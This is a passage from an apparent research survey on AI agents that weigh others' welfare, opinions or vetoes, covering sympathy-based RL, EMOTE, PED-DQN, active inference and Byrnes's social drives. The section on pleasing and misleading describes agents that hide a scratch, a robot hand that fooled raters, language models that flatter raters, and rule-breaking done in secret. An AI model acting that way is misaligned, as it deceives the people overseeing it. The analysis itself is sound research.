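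An earlier version of the work, by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), also covers agents that act at the same time. In that setting, the agent has a probability distribution over the others' reward functions and adds their expected reward to its own at every step. In a version of the box game with both agents present, a selfish first agent scored −24 and the second scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 and raised the second's by 90, so the first agent returned it whenever α₂ exceeded 1/90. When α₂ exceeded 1, the first agent also waited while the second used the key, which swapped their scores from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25 and left the total at −58.

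The agent can also have a separate coefficient for each person. In one test, three agents walk to an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 whenever anybody tramples it. If the acting agent's coefficient for the owner is 0, it walks through the garden, and if it is 1, it goes around. At 10, it builds a fence, even though it loses 50 by doing so, because each trespass by somebody else now counts as a loss of 200. The fence also forces the third agent to take the long way. The 2021 version adds a formula that depends only on the agent who would end up worst off after each agent's outcome is weighted by its coefficient.

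Another variant replaces value functions with skills, and rewards the agent according to the share of those skills that others can still use after it finishes. In one example, five agents may later need a key to a mail room, but they have access to different rooms. With α₁ and α₂ both at 1, the acting agent leaves the key in the nearest room, which two of the five can enter. With α₂ at 5, it takes the key to a room that four can enter, and with α₂ at 25, it takes the key to the distant common area.

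Adding the extra reward at the end can give an agent that expects a penalty a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for the expected-value formula, the best policy still finishes if every step carries a negative reward, later rewards count in full, and finishing is possible. Their proof does not cover other cases.

### Reading rewards off behaviour

*Be Considerate* leaves open where a realistic distribution would come from. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use inverse reinforcement learning instead. Their agent shares its world with another agent that follows a fixed policy, and it sees that agent's states and actions but never its rewards.

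The inference has two steps. A network first learns a value for every action in every state, adjusting the values until the actions that the other actually takes come out on top. The program then works backwards from values to rewards:

inferred reward = value of the action taken − γ × (best value in the next state)

If the action has a value of 10, the best value in the next state is also 10 and γ is 0.9, the action must have brought a reward of 1. The program treats such rewards as the result of events on a list, such as eating a pellet or opening a door. It assumes that the same list applies to both agents and works out a weight for how much each event matters to the other. It then rescales these weights so that their total size, ignoring signs, equals that of the agent's own weights.

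The agent trains on a weighted sum of its own reward and the inferred one. Senadeera and colleagues write β for the agent's own share, so w is 1 − β. They do not fix w in advance. A "sympathy function" recalculates it for each action by predicting the next state and comparing how well the two agents could do from there:

ρ = (best value for the other − best value for the agent) ÷ (largest such gap, in either direction, that any available action would produce)

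w = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(cρ))

The constant c sets how strongly the weight w reacts to ρ. With c at 1, w is 0.62 when ρ is −0.5, meaning the other would be worse off than the agent, and 0.38 when ρ is +0.5, meaning the reverse. This is meant to stop the agent from sacrificing itself when an action would be excellent for the other but terrible for the agent, such as letting a predator eat it. But the function compares only where the two would end up, not how much the action contributed to that, so it gives more weight to whoever would be worse off, much as inequity aversion does.

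In one test, the agent plays the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man must eat all the pellets while a ghost, the other, hunts him. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can hurt the ghost and earns a reward of 50 for doing so. The sympathetic Pac-Man hurt the ghost less often than a selfish one and won more games. The researchers suspect that always staying away from the ghost is an easier policy to learn. In the smallest maze, w averaged 0.73 for actions that hurt the ghost and 0.14 for actions that got Pac-Man killed. With c at 1 and accurate predictions of the next state, w cannot fall below 0.27, so the prediction network was probably wrong about some of the states where Pac-Man died.

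In two other gridworlds, the other agent needed a door opened that only the learning agent could open, for a penalty of 1. The selfish agent had no reason to open it, but the sympathetic agent usually did and still collected its own pellets. When the door shut the other agent in completely, the program inferred that an open door was worth 10.8 to that agent. When the door hid just one of the other agent's pellets, the inferred value was −2.3, and the sympathetic agent opened the door somewhat less often. With a higher c, the sympathetic agent opened the door more often but finished its own task less often.

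### Liquorice imagined as chocolate

Someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice may not understand a friend's pleasure in liquorice until she imagines the friend eating chocolate. *EMOTE* (Senadeera, George and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to infer what another agent values. The observing agent applies its own values, as in self-projection, but first translates the scene to fit the other's aims.

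A network called the Imagination Network receives the scene as the other sees it and produces an altered, "empathetic" scene. It trains on two errors at once:

loss = (1 − δ) × (error in predicting the other's action) + δ × (amount of change to the scene)

The first error is small if the agent, placed in the altered scene, would do what the other did in the real one. The second keeps the alterations to a minimum, and δ sets the balance between the two. Suppose the agent wants green pellets and sees the other walk left, past a green pellet, towards a red one. In the altered scene the two colours are swapped, so the agent would walk left too. The program then feeds this scene to the agent's own Q-network and takes the Q-values it outputs as the other's. It recovers rewards from them by the same backwards calculation as before.

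The method depends on an analogy between the two agents. For everything one agent values, there must be something the other values about as much. The 2023 paper defines the "degree of analogy" as the fraction of features in the world that have such a counterpart. The agents must also share the same possible states and actions, and the learner must know what the other agent perceives and does, as it might if both were robots that share sensor data.

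In the 2024 published version, Senadeera, George and colleagues tested two forms of the network, one that alters the scene feature by feature and one that alters the whole image. They compared these with a hand-written translation that swaps the pellet colours and hides a button the other cannot use. In the assistive games, the agent can press the button to open a door for the other. In the adversarial games, pressing it lets the agent harm the other for a while, and the agent earns reward for doing so. The table shows how often the agent opened the door or harmed the other, then how often it won.

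| Game | Selfish | Earlier sympathy method | EMOTE, by feature | EMOTE, whole image | Hand-made swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive 1, door / win | 0.44 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.99 / 0.93 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.93 |
| Assistive 2, door / win | 0.09 / 0.89 | 0.17 / 0.92 | 0.40 / 0.94 | 0.38 / 0.92 | 0.19 / 0.92 |
| Adversarial 1, harm / win | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.45 / 0.26 | 0.24 / 0.40 | 0.17 / 0.41 | 0.10 / 0.34 |
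| Adversarial 2, harm / win | 0.29 / 0.73 | 0.12 / 0.31 | 0.10 / 0.44 | 0.12 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.33 |

The hand-made swap did the least harm in both adversarial games, though it won less often than EMOTE. In the second assistive game, EMOTE opened the door about twice as often as the swap. Many of these figures have margins of ±0.10 to 0.15, so the smaller differences mean little. A programmer who knows what corresponds to what can protect the other agent better than the learned translation does, but EMOTE found a usable translation without being given one.

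People can also inspect the altered scenes. In the adversarial games, the network usually removed the button from the picture and reversed its on-off status, which makes sense because the other agent is the dangerous one whenever the button is off.

### Caring about an opponent's payoff

Albarracin, Mikeda and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, use a different theory of action. They posted the work in February 2026 and revised it in August. In active inference, an agent prefers the plan with the lowest expected free energy. This is a kind of cost, which goes up the further the expected outcomes are from the ones the agent prefers and goes down the more the agent expects to learn. For each possible move, their agent calculates

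total = (1 − w) × own cost + w × other's cost − expected information about the other

The researchers write λ for w. The agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, so each agent's cost is the negative of its expected payoff. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

With these payoffs, if the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating instead of defecting changes the agent's own expected payoff by −(1 + p) and the other's by 4 − p. If the agent gives the other's payoff weight w and its own 1 − w, the weighted sum of these changes is 5w − p − 1, so the agent should cooperate once w exceeds (1 + p) ÷ 5. This threshold is 0.2 if the other is certain to defect and 0.4 if it is certain to cooperate, because the agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator.

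The agent knows the payoffs from the start, so it doesn't have to infer what the other wants, only how the other tends to behave. It keeps many guesses at once, and each guess covers how inclined the other is to cooperate, how strongly it returns favours, how consistent it is, and how much it values the agent's payoff. After every round, the agent gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the other's move well. When the guesses disagree about the next move, the agent relies more on a simple prediction based on the payoffs and past play.

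In games of 100 rounds between agents with equal w, both cooperated in about 20% of rounds at a w of 0.3, 53% at 0.4, 83% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.7. Learning about the opponent helped most around the threshold. When the researchers fixed one agent's w at 0.7 and set the other's to 0.4, learning raised mutual cooperation from 47% to 53%, an effect they describe as modest. The effect was larger when both agents had a w of 0.4, where cooperation rose from 29% to 53%. At 0.5 and above, learning made almost no difference.

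Planning further ahead could raise or lower cooperation. An agent that plans three moves ahead considers all eight sequences of its own moves and predicts the other's replies to each. When such an agent with a w of 0.4 played an equally empathic partner that looked only one move ahead, mutual cooperation fell from 53% to 46%. These partners hardly reacted to each other's last move, so cooperating now gained little later. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, always copies the other player's previous move. Against it, an agent with a w of 0.3 cooperated in 47% of rounds when it looked one move ahead and in 95% when it looked two ahead. It cooperated more because it could predict that tit-for-tat would repay cooperation, not because it cared more about its partner.

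### Several goals behind one behaviour

Aims have long been difficult to infer from behaviour because different aims can produce the same behaviour. *EMOTE* gives the example of an agent that moves from point A to point B. The agent may be drawn to B, or it may want to get away from A. A person who leaves the bench as the robot arrives may be going for coffee or may be afraid of the robot. The robot can pass if the person is going for coffee but should keep its distance if the person is afraid, and it cannot tell which is true from the walk alone.

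Part of this ambiguity comes from the mathematics of the sympathy method. The value network only has to rank the other's actions correctly within each state. Adding 100 to the value of every action in one state would leave the predicted choices unchanged but change the inferred rewards. It would also change w, because the sympathy function compares the other's values with the agent's. The scenes that EMOTE produces can be ambiguous too. In the second assistive game, the network sometimes turned the button into a desirable pellet, because the other agent kept walking towards the door behind it.

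An observer can find it just as hard to tell spite from indifference. Albarracin and colleagues tried agents that gave the opponent's payoff a negative weight, so that they gained from its losses. Pairs of these agents defected in every round of the game, while pairs of merely selfish ones defected in 99.9% of rounds.

*EMOTE* addresses the difficulty by tying the other's values to the agent's own, so that inference yields one solution instead of many. This makes the inference more consistent, but the solution is correct only if the analogy between the two agents holds. Senadeera and colleagues concede that it fails in two cases. An agent with simple goals will form a crude picture of one with richer goals, and an agent that collects things may find nothing in its own experience that corresponds to another's wish to explore. The analogy would fail in the same way for the asthmatic at the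 bench, unless the robot has something that matters to it about as much as breathing.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues keep all the candidate explanations instead of choosing one. A robot that gives "afraid" a probability of 0.3 can allow for the fear without being sure of it. The worst-case formula is more cautious, but it ignores how likely each candidate is, so a value function with a one-in-a-million chance of being right can determine the decision. The 2021 version mentions observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources of the probabilities but develops none of them.

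An assistant can also help a person without guessing their goal. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues report that other researchers built an assistant that tried to increase a person's control over the situation, and that in some cases it helped more than methods that inferred what the person wanted. They add that such an assistant may preserve control over things the person doesn't want to control.

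### When the estimate is wrong

The agent trains on the reward it infers for the other agent, so any errors in that reward affect what it learns. In the first adversarial game, for example, the earlier sympathy method failed to infer that the other agent minded being harmed, and wrongly inferred that it strongly disliked taking a step or having the button pressed. The agent trained this way did almost as much harm as a selfish one (0.45 against 0.50), but its win rate fell from 0.46 to 0.26.

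Senadeera and colleagues blame the rescaling. Since the inferred weights must add up to a fixed total, one large mistaken weight leaves less for the others. There were already signs of this in the smallest Pac-Man maze, where the ghost's inferred weight for taking a step was −257, nearly as negative as its weight for being hurt (−290). *EMOTE* makes such distortions less likely because its inferred values come from a network that already works on the agent's own scale. In both adversarial games, it inferred that being harmed had a strongly negative value for the other agent.

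A common scale does not make the comparison fair, because two people may differ in how much they care overall. Both the rescaling and the analogy assume they do not. *Be Considerate* relies on the caring coefficients to handle differences in scale, and says that suitable values may be hard to find. It also says that an agent with an inaccurate distribution may do harm while trying to be considerate. For example, an agent that wrongly took the next cook to be tall would put the salt out of reach. The 2021 version suggests testing a finished policy in simulation, under many variations of the environment, before anybody relies on it. This could reveal a fragile policy, but a simulation that also assumed the next cook was tall would not show that the salt was out of reach.

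### Knowing what another wants without caring

An agent that perfectly estimates what another values may still not act kindly. Albarracin and colleagues tested agents that had the full ability to learn about their opponents but a w of 0. Pairs of these agents practically never cooperated, just like pairs of selfish agents without that ability. When both agents had the ability and a w of 0.6, both cooperated in 95% of rounds. *Be Considerate* points out that its caring coefficients can also be negative, in which case an agent would use its knowledge of what others value to hurt them.

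Caring puts an agent at a disadvantage when the other party does not care back. An agent with a w of 0.6 kept cooperating with a selfish partner that defected, and ended up about 5 points behind per round. Learning about the partner did not help. Against an opponent that always defected, the empathic agent predicted the defections almost perfectly and still cooperated nearly every time. Above a w of 0.4, cooperating scores higher whatever the agent expects the other to do, so no prediction can change its choice. This happens partly because cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma gives the other player much more than it takes from the agent. But any fixed weight that is high enough will have the same effect.

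As a remedy, Albarracin and colleagues propose making w depend on how much the other seems to care in return. Their agent already estimates this, but they have not yet connected the estimate to w. The sympathy function lowers the weight when the other would come out ahead, which should limit some losses. But it responds to the two parties' prospects, so it would give less weight to a considerate partner who happens to be doing well, just as it would to an exploiter. Senadeera and colleagues also tested it only with partners that follow fixed policies and so cannot learn to take advantage of a sympathetic agent.

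## Third position: predict what the other would think of the act

On the third position, the agent should predict what the other would think of the act and use that as the other's score. For example, the robot brakes a hand's breadth from the ladder on which the man from the bench is standing. He keeps his balance and loses no time, so on the welfare reading the act has done him almost no harm. His opinion of the act, however, depends on what he thought the robot was doing. He may not mind if it seemed to be going for a screwdriver on the floor, but he will want it out of the workshop if it seemed to be coming for the ladder.

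The case for predicting what the other would think starts from how people treat rules. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a human capacity for norms that includes learning the rules of one's surroundings, following them, and punishing those who break them. People may punish a violation even if it harms no one. Suppose the robot reads the messages on the man's screen to find out when he goes to lunch, and crosses the room then. This serves his welfare because the robot is never in his way, but he would still blame it and stop trusting it near his desk.

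The welfare reading can account for the man's annoyance and lost trust only if he finds out about the messages. Annoyance is unpleasant, so it lowers his welfare, and lost trust lowers the robot's own score once he starts obstructing the robot. If he never finds out, he suffers nothing and trusts the robot as before, but he would object if he knew. Only a score for what he *would* think of the act includes that objection.

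### What an observer takes the agent to be doing

Blame depends heavily on apparent intention, so an agent that wants to predict blame must know what others think it intends. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018) built a model of this, called PublicSelf, in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*. They were interested in conversation. For example, a robot already has an apple and is moving away when a colleague, who holds an apple and a pear, calls out, "Hey, you can get this." He means the pear, because he thinks the robot is looking for one. To understand him, the robot has to infer what he thinks it wants. If it also knew its own aim, it could tell whether his remark rested on a misunderstanding.

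In the simulation, two apples and two pears lie on a field, and the agent is looking for one kind of fruit. An observer watches from a fixed position and sees only the middle of the field. The model divides the field into 175 squares, which gives about 227 million possible arrangements of the fruit. At first it treats all of them as equally likely in the belief that the observer attributes to the agent. Whenever the agent sees something that the observer can see too, the model strikes out the arrangements that contradict it. It then asks how likely the agent's latest movement would be if it wanted apples, and how likely if it wanted pears:

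new probability of "apples" ∝ old probability × chance that an apple-seeker would move this way

A separately trained network supplies these chances. Suppose both aims start at 0.5, and the chance of driving forward is 0.8 for an apple-seeker and 0.2 for a pear-seeker. After one forward move, the observer should put "apples" at 0.8, and after two, at 0.94. If the agent is heading for an apple outside the observer's view, the move is equally likely under both aims, so the estimate stays at 0.5.

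Fukuchi and colleagues then showed videos of six episodes to 11 students, who moved a slider at every frame to rate how likely each aim was. The researchers left out two students who took the agent's starting position as a clue, although the instructions said it was random. When the agent spotted its fruit early and went straight to it, the model's estimates and the students' correlated at 0.90. In misleading episodes, where the agent approached one fruit and then turned away, the correlation fell to 0.46. Some students decided that the agent hadn't noticed the fruit, an explanation the model could not produce. Others seem to have doubted that the agent had any aim.

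In a third kind of episode, the agent left the observer's view, and the model kept even odds between apples and pears throughout. In one of these episodes, three students leaned towards pears. One explained that he could already see an apple in the middle of the field, so a pear was more likely to be out of sight. His reasoning was good, but the agent could not have predicted it because it had never seen that apple.

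PublicSelf stops at the attributed intention, without scoring it or using it to choose a move, so it covers only part of the general scheme. A designer could complete it by giving each intention a value. Suppose the man on the ladder would rate "coming for the ladder" at −8 and "fetching the screwdriver" at 0. If the robot's path makes him 70% sure of the first, his expected score for that path is −5.6. A wider curve that lowers this to 10% raises the score to −0.8, even if both paths are equally safe. The robot therefore has a reason to make its purpose easy to see, but a robot that was coming for the ladder would have the same reason to take the curve.

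### Peers that send their own verdicts

An agent doesn't have to guess at a verdict if the other party sends one. Hostallero, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperation through Reward Reshaping based on Peer Evaluations*, had agents send each other verdicts during training. Their method, PED-DQN, gives every agent two Q-networks. The mission network learns from the agent's own reward and produces the verdicts, while the action network chooses the moves. After each step an agent sends its peers, such as the agents it can observe, this signal:

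signal = own reward + γ × (value of the new situation) − (value expected from the action taken)

A positive signal means that the step went better for the sender than it had expected. Each agent averages the signals it receives and adds them to its own reward:

reshaped reward = own reward + β × average signal

The action network learns from the reshaped reward. Here w is β ÷ (1 + β).

The researchers illustrate the effect with a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives the first agent's reward before and after reshaping.

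| First agent / second agent | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates / cooperates | 3 | 3.11 |
| Cooperates / defects | 0 | 0.10 |
| Defects / cooperates | 4 | 1.11 |
| Defects / defects | 1 | −1.90 |

By this point both agents expect the other to cooperate. If the agent defects, a cooperating peer expects 3 but gets 0, so it sends −3, which reduces the agent's payoff from 4 to about 1. A defecting peer expects 4 but gets 1, so it also sends −3, which reduces the agent's payoff from 1 to about −2. Whatever the peer does, defecting earns the agent 1 more and lowers the peer's payoff by 3. With these payoffs, the agent therefore does better by cooperating when β exceeds 1/3, or w exceeds 0.25.

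The signal resembles an opinion but is closer to the welfare reading, because it measures how a step changed the sender's own prospects. A peer sends the same −3 for an accident as for a betrayal. Like a human opinion, though, the signal depends on what the sender is used to. A peer that has come to expect defection sends 0 when it happens, but it would still send +3 for unexpected cooperation, so the incentive to cooperate remains.

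Hostallero and colleagues tested the method in two larger games. In one, eight agents in a circle each have a target number of gems and can pass gems to their neighbours, which reduces the reward of both giver and receiver by 1 per gem. A selfish agent that has reached its target has no reason to relay gems to others. PED-DQN got clearly more reward than selfish learners and than QMIX, an established method that trains all agents on a shared reward, using information about the whole game during training. QMIX got the gems to the right places but gave too little weight to the penalty for moving them.

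In the other game, predators gain by catching prey together and by saving energy, and a catch takes at least three of them. In one version, hunting brought the highest reward overall, but a half-hearted attempt could leave the predators worse off. Selfish agents saved their energy, PED-DQN agents hunted, and QMIX agents compromised between the two. Selfish agents did surprisingly well in a version that rewarded balancing the two, since they could catch prey that happened to come near. The agents exchange signals only during training, not before they act.

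### When expected displeasure outweighs a preference

The robots in *Modeling the subjective perspective of consciousness* (Rudrauf, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues, 2021) consider another's viewpoint before each move. They run on the projective consciousness model, a theory in which consciousness presents the world as a scene in perspective. Each robot has a preference between 0 and 1 for every object and every other robot, with 0.5 as neutral. The larger something appears in the robot's scene, the more that preference counts. The robot scores each imagined scene by how far it falls short of an ideal that is both pleasant and certain.

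The robot first calculates this cost from its own position for each move it might make. Then it imagines the scene from the other robot's position, with the preferences it believes the other has, and calculates the cost again. It chooses the move with the lowest weighted average of the two costs. Rudrauf and colleagues distinguish two ways the other can affect a robot. The robot may come to like what the other likes, or it may keep its own preferences but refrain from acting on them. Their example of the second is a person who doesn't do what he wants because it might displease an authority figure.

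In one simulation with two robots and two cubes, each robot liked a different cube, and the second robot had no feelings about the first. The researchers ran 100 trials of 70 steps under each of three conditions. When the first robot had no worries about the second, it approached its cube. When it believed that the second robot disliked it (a rating of 0.15), it still tried to reach the cube but took a detour to stay out of the second robot's sight. In the last condition, it also imagined that the second robot was always looking at it. It then tended to move away, and in the illustrated run it never reached the cube.

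In the two worried conditions, the other's viewpoint counted 12.5 times as much as the robot's own, which makes w about 0.93. At this weight, expected displeasure can outweigh a preference, but a strong enough preference would still win, which it could not do against a check that stops an action at run time. The researchers' listed settings seem to give the other's viewpoint no weight in the unworried condition, so some of the change may come from the weight rather than the belief.

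The researchers intended this as a toy model of social anxiety. It also shows a drawback of the third position, because the first robot gave up something it wanted in order to avoid the second robot's bad opinion, when the second robot was in fact indifferent.

### Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks people have a built-in reward for something close to each reading. He treats the brain as a reinforcement learner with dozens of innate rewards, such as one for eating when hungry. In *Social drives 1* (2025), he traces several social rewards to a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and sorts them by whether we see the other person as a friend and whether that person is thinking about us.

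| | The other is not thinking about me | The other is thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I want them to be happy | Approval Reward: I want them to think well of me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: I want to pick a fight |

Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant when a friend seems happy and unpleasant when a friend seems to suffer. Byrnes thinks it produces much of our wish to help and part of our moral reasoning. But a person can end the unpleasant feeling not only by helping the sufferer but also by looking away, or by deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, doesn't matter or is really fine. Sympathy alone would also give us some reason to slip a harmless antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against his wishes. Byrnes thinks that Approval Reward usually stops us, just as the judgement reading prevents unwanted help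 in the example of the workshop crate.

In *Social drives 2* (2025), Byrnes uses Approval Reward to explain why people seek credit and status, avoid blame and follow norms. They care most about the opinions of friends and people they admire, which is why 13-year-olds copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds. Approval Reward also explains pride in his account, because the brain can produce a reward from a thought alone. A person who imagines an admired friend approving of his baggy jeans faintly feels the pleasure of being praised for them. Byrnes guesses that some people do this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing.

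This would also explain why people follow norms even when nobody could find out if they broke them. Someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside may still feel anxious despite knowing it can't escape. Similarly, knowing that a friend will never hear of a misdeed doesn't immediately remove the discomfort of imagining the friend's reaction. Byrnes is confident of this only for the short term, and he gives reasons to expect that people who are sure they'll get away with something will break norms more often.

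A commenter on the piece objected that approval cannot explain where punishment came from, because punishing a liar wins the approval of honest people only if they already read punishment as a sign that one values honesty. Byrnes replied that people first get angry for ordinary reasons at those who make their lives worse, such as a sister who wants sushi when they want pizza. Once everyone has learned to read anger as a sign of what a person cares about, people can use it to impress others. The reply is plausible, but Byrnes admits that he hasn't worked out how someone comes to count as an enemy. The theory is also speculative, since nobody has yet identified the groups of neurons he has in mind.

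Byrnes has strong doubts about giving Approval Reward to a very capable AI, though he doesn't claim to have proved that it would fail. Reinforcement learners will not have it unless somebody programs it in, and nobody knows how to do that. Pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule would not be enough, because he expects such a robot to want to be *noticed* following rules, and it could still break them in secret. An AI would also not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. In humans, the reward is weaker when the other person seems unimportant, and a far more capable machine might come to see us as unimportant.

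He has considered fixing the friend-or-enemy setting permanently at "friend", which would remove spite. But he suspects that a mind without spite could not properly simulate a person who feels it, so a little spite might have to remain, perhaps only during training. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, from the same project, still treats the choice of reward function for a brain-like AI as an open question.

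### Pleasing, misleading and choosing the judge

The main objection to the third position is that an agent can improve the other's opinion of an act without improving the act. Suppose the robot scratches a workpiece. Reporting the scratch takes time, so the robot's own score is −1, and the man will be annoyed, so the other's score is −2. If the robot turns the scratched side down, it loses no time and the man doesn't notice, so both scores are 0. With w at 0.5, reporting scores −1.5 and hiding scores 0, so the robot hides the scratch even though it predicts the man's opinion accurately.

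This can happen without any plan to deceive. In a 2017 experiment, people rated video clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding the ball, because training reinforced whatever the raters liked. A language model trained on human ratings is in the same position whenever its raters cannot check an answer, since they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. The model can also earn approval by agreeing with raters, if they like being told they are right.

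Byrnes finds the same faults in people. According to *Social drives 2*, the wish for credit can make people want to help, but it can also lead them to feign ignorance, sugar-coat, lie and flatter. People also choose who judges them. Someone whose friends dislike his interests may see less of them and find new friends who share those interests. Powerful people surround themselves with flunkies, partly because it feels nice and partly because subordinates who want to please them stop disagreeing. A robot could similarly ask for feedback only from a colleague who always approves.

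The other person can also manipulate the agent. Byrnes points out in *Social drives 1* that if I care how you feel, you can influence me by what you feel or pretend to feel. A man who wants the robot out of the workshop could act frightened whenever it moves. The robots in the projective consciousness model can't be tricked this way, because each one shows its real emotion.

The robot does somewhat better by predicting what the man would think if he saw everything, as in the case of the lamp cable. Hiding the scratch might then score −8, because he would mind the concealment more than the damage. The weighted sum for hiding falls to −4, and the robot reports the scratch. But this score comes from the robot's own model of the man, and somebody has to train that model. If the training data are his actual reactions, the model will learn that he is content when scratches face down. If the robot's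 reward can also change the model, the model may come to predict that he approves of whatever the robot does.

### Better-informed, earlier and more numerous judges

Designers can try to protect the verdict by changing what the judge knows, when the judge decides, or how many judges there are. Some comparisons by Hostallero and colleagues show what makes a verdict informative, although they didn't test any of these protections. Flattery also couldn't influence the peers in their study, because each peer calculated its signal from its own reward.

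If the man judges with hindsight, he gives his verdict on Friday, after he has used the workpiece. The robot then gains nothing by turning the workpiece scratch-side down on Monday, unless it can keep the scratch hidden until Saturday. In a variant of PED-DQN, agents sent their immediate reward instead of the full signal. Their performance in the gem game got worse after the first quarter of training, because passing a gem lowers both agents' reward immediately and the benefit comes later. The full signal, which includes a forecast of later rewards, worked much better.

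Immediate rewards did work in a version of the hunting game that rewarded either hunting or saving energy. All rewards in that version came at the end of the episode, so the peers were in effect judging by results. The agents they judged learned to hunt, but more slowly than agents that received forecasts. Agents therefore seem to learn better from judgments that consider later consequences than from judgments of the moment, and waiting for the results seems to slow learning. Neither game shows whether waiting would expose an agent that hides things.

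The man could instead judge the robot's plan before it acts. If the robot's reward depends only on his verdict on the plan, it gains nothing by making the result look good afterwards. But he must be able to follow the plan and foresee where it leads. In another simulation by Rudrauf and colleagues, a cube that the robot disliked stood between it and a cube that it liked. The robot turned its back on both when it looked one step ahead, but when it looked three steps ahead, it put up with the disliked cube for a while and went around it. A judge who thinks only one step ahead would reject such a detour, and a robot rewarded for his approval would learn to propose plans with pleasant first steps.

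Asking in advance does have one advantage over predicting. The student who reasoned that a pear must be out of sight used information that the agent didn't have, so the agent couldn't have predicted his reasoning even with a better model. He could have shared that information if the agent had asked.

Using several judges makes deception harder if they know different things. A colleague at the next bench, for example, may see the underside of the workpiece. In the gem game, Hostallero and colleagues compared agents that heard from one neighbour, both neighbours, or agents up to two places away. Hearing from both neighbours worked best. The researchers suggest that one neighbour provides too little information, while agents further away react to things the receiving agent cannot observe. But averaging the verdicts can hide one person's serious objection, as the expected-value formula hid Carl's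 loss when the robot left the trolley by the door.

Agents' judgments of their peers help less when they depend on the judgments those agents have received. Hostallero and colleagues tested a single-network version of PED-DQN, in which each agent judged its peers using values that already included its peers' judgments of it. This version did worse than the full method in the gem game. In the hunting game that rewarded either extreme, the agents mostly saved their energy and missed the larger reward they could have earned by hunting. The researchers think a poor judgment early in training could spread from agent to agent and last until the end.

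Even independent judges offer little protection if the robot can choose who sees its work. It could save its riskier crossings for the night shift, when the only person in the workshop is the colleague who never complains.

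## Fourth position: let the other's viewpoint block an action

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain for the agent outweighs any objection. With w at 0.5, the workshop robot scores the detour at 2.5 and the shortcut behind the person's chair at 1, so it takes the detour. If a rush order raises the shortcut's own score from 10 to 14, its total rises to 3 and the robot takes it, although the person at the bench minds as much as before. If the robot instead vetoed every action with an other's score below −5, it would reject the shortcut however high the shortcut's own score.

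A separate check also makes it easier to find out why an agent refused an action. The check can report which condition the action failed, while a low total score may come from many small terms. If the check runs beside a controller that works without it, engineers can test the check on its own.

### When one vehicle gives way

In *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, each agent's utility depends on what all the agents do at the same time. For example, vehicles A and B reach a narrow stretch of road that only one can enter at a time. A needs 20 time units to get through and B needs 10, so B would lose more by waiting than A would.

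| Vehicle A / vehicle B | Utility for A | Utility for B |
|---|---|---|
| Drives / waits | 1 | 0.8 |
| Waits / drives | 0.9 | 1 |
| Waits / waits | 0 | 0 |
| Drives / drives | −∞ | −∞ |

A's best outcome is the first row and B's is the second. The two are in conflict because no row is best for both. (The printed formula for this test has "true" and "false" the wrong way round, but the definition in words is clear.)

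As in the 2018 algorithm by Kampik and colleagues, an agent in a conflict still pursues its own best outcome if every agent's acceptability function allows it. Otherwise it does its part in the acceptable combination of actions with the highest product of utilities. Multiplying the utilities favours outcomes that are good for both agents over outcomes that are excellent for one and poor for the other.

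In this example, both vehicles find it unacceptable for both to drive or for both to wait. Under the simplest version of the algorithm, they still crash. A's best outcome is to drive while B waits, which both find acceptable, so A drives. B reasons the same way and drives too. Each plan passed the veto only because the vehicle making it assumed that the other would wait. In two improved versions, each agent allows for the other following the same approach, and they choose the outcome with the higher product. The product is 0.8 if A goes first and 0.9 if B does, so A waits.

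The acceptability function limits the other party's power as well as the agent's. Without it, an agent would be in conflict whenever it could help somebody by making a large sacrifice, and Kampik and colleagues point out that most societies would not call this a conflict. An objection therefore blocks an action only if the rules recognize it. Kampik and colleagues leave these rules to the designer of each application. In their second example, two people choose a concert, and the only rule keeps one of them away from the Stravinsky concert because the venue has banned that person, not because the companion objects.

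Both examples are easier than real traffic. Every agent can observe everything, and all of them run the same kind of program.

### Behaviour that others can explain

An agent could also work out for itself what others will accept. In *Computing Social Behaviours Using Agent Models*, Felli, Miller and colleagues (2015) give the agent models of itself, of the other, and of how the other sees the agent. Each model consists of possible sets of beliefs, rules for how observations change them, and a list of the actions plausible under each set.

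They illustrate this with a story. A peasant needs the trustworthy White Knight to help him kill a monster, but he meets the Black Knight and mistakes him for the White one. One hunter can kill the monster if it is asleep, but it takes two if it is awake. Only the knight can see whether it is asleep or awake, and he has agreed to signal this with a whistle. The peasant may be too scared to attack the monster if it is awake.

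If the Black Knight has no model of the peasant, he cannot foresee this fear and has no plan that is sure to work. If he does model the peasant, he finds a plan in which he signals that the monster is asleep when it is awake, and the peasant attacks. If he also models what the peasant expects of the White Knight, he finds the flaw in this plan. The White Knight would kill a sleeping monster by himself, so after the signal the peasant expects to hear it scream as it dies. When he hears nothing, he cannot explain the signal and realizes that something is wrong with his knight.

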